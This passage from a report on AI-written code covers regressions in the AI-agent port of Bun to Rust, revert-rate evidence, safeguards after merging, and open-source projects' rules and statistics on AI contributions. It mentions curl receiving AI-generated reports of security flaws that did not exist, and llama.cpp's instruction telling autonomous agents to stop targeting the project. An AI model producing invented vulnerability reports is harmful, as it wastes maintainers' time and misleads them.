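The Zig original looks almost the same, but Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call inside it always runs. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line, including the call, from release builds, the versions that users install. This broke automatic page refreshing for some web developers, although it still worked in debug builds.

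Another regression would have been obvious to anyone who read the line. The agents set a storage limit to 64, labeled with a comment as a "stand-in" for a later phase, where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had harshly criticized Bun's code long before the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines. The 19 regressions support his objection with respect to translation mistakes. The objection is weaker for memory errors, because Rust's compiler checks for many of them regardless of what the tests cover. That protection is incomplete in the 4% of the code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer takes over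 some of the compiler's responsibility.

Kling reported no regressions in Ladybird, which used a stricter check requiring identical bytecode. But Bun's Rust code, at about 780,000 lines, is about 30 times as long as Ladybird's.

### What happened to Bun afterwards

Sumner merged the port on May 14 and put it first into "canary" builds, early versions for people willing to try them, rather than a stable version. Anthropic's Claude Code began using it on June 17. Sumner says it started 10% faster on Linux but otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Willison confirmed part of this in July by searching his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the number of a Bun version that hadn't yet been released.

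Prisma, a database company, ran the Rust version in production. It tried the new version partly because it had reproduced a memory leak in the old one, and Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the new version handled the company's problems "perfectly". Sumner also reports that the first Rust release fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Some of those fixes came from work done after the port.

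The stable release took much longer than the translation. Piirainen, a long-time user, complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the release had slipped repeatedly from its announced date of July 7 and that the project had over 5,000 open pull requests. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the release on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. The release also contained many new features, so the port can't account for the whole delay.

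It is unclear how many more regressions have turned up since. Bun lists 202 fixed issues in version 1.4.1, and Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) lists 166 in October. These totals don't separate mistakes in the port from older bugs, so 19 is best read as a minimum.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Some companies are reading less of their code, though most haven't decided to stop reading it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the earlier 21.2.

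The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers responded by doing less on each one:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning patches that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. If human review had been stopping many patches bad enough to undo, cutting it back this far should have produced more reverts. However, AI reviewers may have caught some of the same faults, and people may have kept the riskiest patches for themselves.

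But many faults go unnoticed or unreported, and developers often repair a bad patch instead of undoing it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could be for old bugs or new ones, and the researchers had no bug reports to distinguish them. They did find that in the two weeks after an AI-written patch, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

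Users can also get more bad patches while the revert rate stays flat, because a fixed share of a larger number of patches is a larger number of bad ones. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times. The delay between merging and reverting a patch distorts the rate less. The company's volume grew by about 8% a month, so if reverts usually come a month after the merge, the measured rate would be only about 8% too low (1.84% instead of 2%, for example). The researchers conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, and say that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

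Review has also decreased outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers are writing fewer comments per thousand lines in repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. These figures don't measure how much code goes unread, since the author may have read it, and a reviewer may read carefully and approve without commenting.

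### Safeguards after the merge

A team that merges patches without reading them has to rely more on finding mistakes afterward. It can release a change to a few users first, monitor the program for errors, and quickly reverse the change if it fails. Bun's canary builds worked this way. The 19 regressions surfaced before the stable release, and anyone affected could go back to the last Zig version. Bun's team also added 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous fuzzing of the code that reads files. Claude writes fixes for the bugs the fuzzer finds, but people review them.

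A small trial group will usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, a group that runs 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of encountering it.

Monitoring can catch a fault only if the fault produces a signal. In Prisma's other problem with the old version of Bun, the program could stop reaching its database after a pause without reporting an error. The fault in the multiples-of-5 patch to `paginate` would be even harder to notice, because users can see an extra blank page but can't see that a page is missing.

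| Mistake | First sign after release | What reversing the patch leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Crash on a common input | Error reports, within hours | Interrupted work |
| Slow memory leak | Memory use that climbs for days | Little |
| `paginate` drops the last items | None until a user misses one | Decisions people made from a short list |
| Wrong amounts saved to a database | A complaint or an audit | Every wrong amount already saved |
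| Missing security check | None until an attacker finds it | Whatever the attacker took |
| A second copy of `ceil_div` | None | Nothing, but nobody has a reason to reverse it |

The claim that "corrections are cheap" holds for the first two rows. In the next three, undoing the patch stops further harm but doesn't repair the harm already done, which depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed. The problem in the last row never appears in an error log, so Lopopolo's team has agents search for code that has it.

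A merged patch also gets harder to revert over time. If agents merge twenty more patches that rely on the new `paginate`, reverting it may break them, so a team that merges quickly has less time to find a mistake while it is still easy to remove.

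## Open-source projects' rules on AI-generated contributions

The companies in the previous section chose the agents whose code they merged and could see everything those agents did, but maintainers of open-source projects get pull requests from strangers. They usually can't tell which agent, if any, wrote a patch, how many attempts it took, or whether the sender has read it. Sending a patch has also become very easy. At Kyverno, which manages rules for computer clusters, the debate about AI began with a chat message that read "20 PRs opened in 15 minutes", according to CNCF, the foundation that supports the project.

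Many projects now have written rules. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) tracked 92 files devoted entirely to a project's AI policy and found that projects had created 84 of them in 2026. The rules differ in what maintainers examine to apply them, and many projects combine several kinds.

| What maintainers examine | Example | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| How the code was made | Zig | No AI-written code or text |
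| How the code was made | Linux kernel | Patches written with AI help carry an "Assisted-by" line |
| What the contributor understands | Ghostty | Contributors must be able to explain the change without AI |
| Who is sending it | DataFusion | A limit on open pull requests |
| Only the patch | Linux Foundation | AI-written code gets the same review as any other code |

### Bans on AI-written code

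Zig, the programming language that Bun's developers moved away from, has one of the strictest rules. Its policy, which Hora and colleagues quote, is headed "Strict No LLM / No AI Policy" and covers prose as well as code. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind coding agents.)

Some projects ban or restrict AI-generated code because of copyright, a concern that testing can't address. A model can reproduce code from its training data, and a project that merges this code may have no right to distribute it. QEMU, which simulates one kind of computer on another, declines any contribution that its maintainers believe came from AI, because they consider the legal status of such code "ill-defined". The developers of NetBSD, an operating system, treat LLM output as "presumed to be tainted code" and need written approval from the project's core team to commit it. *To Ban or not to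 Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) lists both rules as they stood in February 2026.

Other projects ban AI to save review time. COSMIC, a desktop environment from the computer maker System76, began refusing LLM-written code, comments and pull request descriptions in autumn 2026, according to the Linux news site Linuxiac. Contributors now confirm in the pull request form that they have used none. COSMIC had previously required them to disclose AI-generated code and understand their submissions. Jeremy Soller of System76 said that first-time contributors kept sending unplanned, LLM-written changes that the team rarely accepted but still had to review. The ban doesn't cover the packaging files that outside projects maintain for themselves, which the team checks mainly for their security settings.

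According to *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a directory kept by the analyst firm RedMonk, bans on AI-generated contributions were first concentrated in low-level systems such as NetBSD, QEMU and the Linux distribution Gentoo. By April 2026, the directory also listed bans at the image editor GIMP, the text editor gedit and two projects for making or playing games.

One objection to a ban is that it rejects correct patches. A person and an agent could easily write the same formula for `paginate`, but a project with a ban would accept it only from the person.

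Maintainers worried about copyright can argue that they need to know where code came from, but this is a weak reason to reject a one-line formula. The maintainers of Godot, a game engine, presume that changes of fewer than 15 lines are trivial, partly because copyright generally doesn't cover them.

Whether a ban meant to save review time is worthwhile depends on how many good patches the project loses. COSMIC seems to lose few, by Soller's account. SwiftTerm would lose more, since de Icaza finds recent AI-assisted fixes there roughly right.

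### The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, chose instead to have contributors disclose AI use. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the rule shipped with Linux 7.0. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code. Contributors who had help from AI say so on a separate line of the commit message, the note that accompanies each recorded change.

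That second line originally named the tool and the model, as in this example from the kernel's documentation:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The last two words are the names of code analysis tools. In July 2026, Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", because naming it gave AI companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the change but hesitated to apply it without a consensus. He said that at least one maintainer was removing the lines from patches before merging them. By September, Hora and colleagues reported that the kernel's developers had dropped the requirement to name a model. News reports were still describing the older format in October.

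Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, wanted to abolish the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised AI products, and that it wasn't clear why kernel developers wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who posts as Greg KH (2026), replied that the information helps him decide how to review a patch. The wording doesn't matter to him as long as something shows that the patch "needs to be evaluated differently" from one a person wrote alone. He said he can ask about a missing line, and that contributors who lie are responsible for doing so.

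Another participant pointed out that people break every kernel rule sometimes, so occasional breaches don't make this one worthless. The more serious problem is that the line will become less useful as AI use becomes normal. If nearly every patch carries it, reviewers can't use it to decide which patches to read first.

A proposal from Konstantin Ryabitsev would keep it informative. He suggested recording what the AI did, for example:

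```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

The word "tests" would be especially useful to a reviewer, since a model's tests can share the misunderstandings in its code.

Other projects have different disclosure rules, so a contributor who follows one project's rule can unknowingly break another's. RustPython's maintainers ask contributors which tool they used and how much it helped, and forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add automatically. The maintainers of requests, a Python library, accept work done with an LLM, but the contributor must remove any AI co-author line and take responsibility for the code.

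Disclosure can also work against honest contributors if reviewers reject labelled patches more readily. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts software for running cloud services, tells reviewers in its policy, revised in September 2026, that the label "is not grounds for rejection" and that the same quality standard applies with or without it. Reviewers can follow that rule and still read a labelled patch more carefully, as Kroah-Hartman wants to do.

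### Whether the contributor understands the patch

The developers of Ghostty, a terminal program, allow AI but require contributors to understand all the code. Their policy, reproduced in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes "without the aid of AI tools". The maintainers of CloudNativePG, which runs databases on computer clusters, hold the person who submits a patch solely responsible for it and say that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer's question.

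Maintainers give two main reasons for such rules. The first is accountability, since somebody has to answer questions about the change and repair it later. The second is training, since open-source work has long taught people to program. Kyverno's maintainers argue that contributors who submit code they can't explain miss that benefit. Some projects keep AI out of their easiest work for this reason. Hora and colleagues found policy changes that forbid AI on issues labelled as easy and supplied with instructions, which projects often set aside for beginners.

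A rule that contributors must understand their patches will sometimes lead maintainers to reject a correct one. Maintainers can answer that questioning the contributor is one of the easier ways to find out whether a patch is correct. For example, a maintainer might ask why the `paginate` patch checks for multiples of 5, and a contributor who had thought about page sizes would see the mistake.

But the contributor can pass a reviewer's question to the agent. Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the data query tool DataFusion, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that his comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. He says he learns little from these exchanges because he could have questioned an AI himself. A maintainer of typescript-eslint, which checks code for mistakes, compared this kind of review to "babysitting someone's Claude instance".

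This may be why many projects that accept AI-written code forbid contributors to use AI in discussions. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of the policies they studied ban AI in comments or discussions, almost twice the share that ban it in code. The ban can exclude people who use AI to write in a second language. The maintainers of Directus, a data management tool, avoid this by letting contributors use AI to help draft or translate their messages.

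### Limits on who can send patches

Some maintainers decide which pull requests to read based on who sent them. Ghostty's developers use a system called Vouch, in which an established member must vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. They also keep a public list of people who send bad AI-generated work. Anyone on the list is barred from contributing again, and other projects may use the list too. Such a list can be harsh on someone who made one careless submission.

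Projects can cap open pull requests without judging the sender. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) reports that GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests altogether in February 2026, and that in June it let them limit how many each outside user can have open at once. Lamb says that DataFusion introduced such limits after some contributors submitted more than ten pull requests in a day.

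A cap on each person's open pull requests stops one person from flooding a project, but it does little about many people who each send one bad patch. Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work, and found that 1,074 people had opened them. The typical author had opened one, and the most prolific had opened 52. A limit of three open pull requests would have stopped few of these people, unless they also had many unflagged ones open.

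Lamb also plans to review patches in a different order, giving priority to people who use the software, previous contributors, patches that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He used to put newcomers first because the project needed more programmers. Now it receives more code than its maintainers can read, and long-standing contributors sometimes wait weeks for a review.

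The strongest objection is that this blocks the usual way of joining open-source projects. Newcomers need merged patches to earn trust, and need trust to get patches reviewed. Lamb acknowledges the problem and expects motivated people to find a way. He also thinks newcomers lose less than they used to, because AI tools can teach programming faster than overworked maintainers. That addresses the concern about learning, but projects still need new maintainers, and newcomers who learn from AI tools don't get to know the people who run a project that way.

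Some evidence suggests that newcomers are already doing worse. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which pull requests increased in 2025 and a smaller share were merged. The merge rate for people who contributed only once fell relative to the rate for others. This doesn't show that rules about newcomers caused the fall, since one-time contributors may have started sending worse patches.

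### Judging only the patch

As of September 2025, the Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* permits AI-generated contributions. It notes that open-source projects have always judged contributions on their merits, and recommends that development and review of AI-generated code "be treated no differently". Contributors must still check that the AI tool's terms don't conflict with the project's licence, and that they have permission for any third-party code in its output. The foundation lets individual projects set their own rules, so it can host the Linux kernel even though Kroah-Hartman wants to review AI-assisted patches differently.

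The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a collection of command-line settings, write that they aren't "interested in policing tooling". The curl project, which develops a program for transferring data, applies the same licensing and quality requirements whether or not the contributor used AI. Under this kind of rule, nobody has to guess how a patch was made, and good patches are accepted either way.

Judging patches on their merits requires somebody to examine every one. If agents produce ten times as many pull requests and nine in ten are useless, this takes ten times as much work as before. Automatic testing wouldn't remove enough of that work, because the maintainers in METR's study would have merged fewer than half of the patches that had passed the tests.

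Projects can reduce the load without asking about AI by making contributors do more before anyone reviews their work. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires every pull request to be linked to an issue that maintainers consider ready for work. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to paste in the results of tests they ran locally. For `paginate`, a project might ask for results from three page sizes, and the multiples-of-5 patch would fail before a maintainer saw it. An agent could invent the results, but a script can rerun the tests to check them.

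### How common each kind of rule is

Several surveys have counted these policies, though they cover different projects and ask different questions.

| Survey | What it covers | Allow AI | Oppose or ban AI | Require disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | 118 policies, from 1,000 popular repositories | 78% | 22% | 51% |
| Hora and colleagues | 281 policies, from 2,000 popular repositories and 36 selected projects or organizations | 83.3% | 14.9% | 48.8% |
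| Linux Foundation | 234 contributors and maintainers | 35% of all projects | 10% of all projects | 76% of policies |

*Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports Linux Foundation figures, published in October 2026, showing that 23% of projects plan to write an AI policy and 32% have none and don't plan one. Among projects with a policy, about 78% permit AI, which matches Hora and Robbes's result.

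Estimates of how many projects have a policy differ. The figure is 45% in the Linux Foundation's survey, but Hora and colleagues found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories they examined, or 12%. People who answer a survey about AI may be more likely to come from projects that have discussed it. Hora and colleagues also looked only in particular files, so they would have missed rules published elsewhere.

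Hora and colleagues compare their 83.3% with the earlier 78% and see no sign that projects are becoming more restrictive. The comparison is weak evidence because the samples differ and because the earlier study's 22% includes projects that only discourage AI, while Hora and colleagues' 14.9% counts only those that forbid it in code. RedMonk's list of new bans is compatible with these figures, since the number of bans can rise while the share of policies that are bans falls.

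Most projects that allow AI-generated contributions set conditions. In Hora and colleagues' sample, 67.3% of the policies require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and 43.4% make the contributor explicitly accountable. Yang and colleagues classified the rules of 67 prominent projects and communities by the reasoning behind them. Forty allow AI under special rules about disclosure, responsibility or evidence, 14 exclude it as an unacceptable risk, and 13 rely on the standards they already apply to everyone. Yang and colleagues chose projects that had explicit AI rules, so these proportions don't represent open source as a whole.

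Open-source projects seem to worry about review time more often than copyright. RedMonk rated the emphasis in 72 formal policies and found that most put quality and the burden on reviewers ahead of legal risk. The ratings reflect one firm's reading, and some of the policies were suggested by its readers.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI submissions. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%, and 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. These figures are based on maintainers' impressions, and those who feel overwhelmed may remember the bad submissions best.

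Raskin and colleagues counted only pull requests with a term such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or label. They searched 10,000 popular repositories up to the end of July 2026 and found such pull requests in only 76. Monthly numbers rose from a handful in mid-2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed about level through July. These numbers are a lower bound on slop, because most maintainers close a bad pull request without renaming or labelling it. They can't be used to test the 25% estimate, but they show that public labelling is concentrated in a few projects. Two projects, the AI library transformers and the Python library click, account for 42% of the labelled pull requests.

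Only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests disclosed AI use upfront, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These rates can't be generalized to all AI users, since careful contributors who disclose are probably less likely to have their work called slop. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* reports that about one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation's survey said they never mention their use of AI. Some may not admit this even in a survey.

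The typical flagged pull request had one commit and changed two files, the same as in a large study of pull requests from before coding agents. But maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests (0.6%), compared with about 85% in the older study, and typically closed the rest within about six hours.

Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers gave no reason for most of the closures or labels, but their own table shows 439 such cases, about a quarter of the total. Of those, 339 were in transformers and click, so maintainers in the other projects usually did give a reason. The next table groups the reasons in the study by what the maintainer objected to. A pull request can have more than one reason, and the table leaves out reasons posted by bots.

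| Objection | Times given | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The patch itself | 669 | Makes no sense, adds nothing, duplicates other work, doesn't fix the bug |
| How it was made | 274 | Breaks the project's AI policy (141), "looks AI to me" (117) |
| Project procedure | 116 | Ignores the template, takes over somebody else's issue |
| The sender | 102 | Suspicious account, no reply to questions |
| No reason given | 439 | |

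In 58% of the rejections where maintainers gave a reason, the reason concerned the patch itself. They could have rejected many of these pull requests without any rule about AI. Raskin and colleagues caution that people may decide by instinct and then give a respectable reason, so suspicion of AI may have prompted more rejections than the table suggests.

Nobody checked whether AI had written all these patches. Their authors protested in 4.1% of cases, and some said they had used no AI. Others who felt wrongly accused may have left without arguing, so the share of mistaken accusations is unknown.

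### curl's security reports

curl's experience suggests that low-quality AI work may decrease without a ban. The project's developers investigate reports of possible security holes before other work. In 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that AI-generated reports of problems that didn't exist were overwhelming the project. curl offered rewards for genuine discoveries, and its developers concluded that the money encouraged people to invent problems. In January 2026, BleepingComputer reported that the project was ending the rewards.

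By April, according to Help Net Security, Stenberg said the project had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving a growing number of very good reports, almost all written with the help of AI.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ending the rewards. AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, and the people using them may have become more careful. Security reports are easier to judge than most patches, because a good report shows how to trigger the flaw and a developer can try it. A patch may work perfectly and still be unwelcome if it adds a feature nobody asked for.

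If curl had banned AI in 2025, it would have either turned away the useful reports of 2026 or received them from people who hid their use of AI. Maintainers who adopt a ban mainly to save review time should therefore set a date to reconsider it. Projects often revise their rules. Of the 92 policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 51% had changed since their creation. Some changes tightened the rules, while at least one project dropped a ban.

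### What a rule can enforce

Maintainers sometimes find direct evidence of AI, such as an agent's name left in a commit, but Raskin and colleagues found this given as a reason only seven times. More often, maintainers rely on style. One kernel developer says careless AI patches are easy to recognize by their ornate descriptions, useless comments and needless renaming, but a contributor can remove those signs by tidying up the patch and rewriting the description.

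A ban can make accusations of AI use less accurate as more people obey it. Suppose a project gets 100 pull requests, 60 of them written with AI, and its maintainers recognize 70% of those but also wrongly suspect 10% of the other 40. They reject 42 AI-written patches and 4 human ones, so about 9% of their accusations are wrong. If the people behind 50 of the AI-written pull requests then obey the ban and stop contributing, the project loses contributors who were willing to follow its rules. The maintainers now reject 7 AI-written patches and the same 4 human ones, so 36% of their accusations are wrong.

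A ban can be useful even when maintainers can't detect AI-generated code. It gives them a reason to close an unwanted pull request quickly, and a contributor who signs a false statement has clearly broken the rules if the truth comes out. That statement may be worth having for a project worried about copyright, even though it can't prevent copied code. A disclosure rule also depends on honesty. The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, try to encourage disclosure by promising not to penalize AI use and by rejecting patches they suspect of undisclosed use. A mistaken suspicion would again harm an innocent contributor.

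Rules addressed to the agents themselves have a similar limit, because they work only on agents that read and follow them. The maintainers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, tell any agent working without human oversight to stop and remove the project from its list of targets.

Other requirements don't depend on how the code was written. GitHub can count a user's open pull requests, a script can check that an issue exists and rerun the tests, and a maintainer can see whether the sender replies. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label pull requests that seem to come entirely from an agent as "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds. A human author can correct a mistaken label with a short reply.

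Some of the policy changes that Hora and colleagues collected ask contributors for evidence. One is to "gate contributions on evidence, not permission", and another requires proof that an AI-assisted patch works. These rules shift some of the checking to the sender, but a project still needs a maintainer to decide questions the evidence can't settle, such as how many pages `paginate` should return for an empty list.
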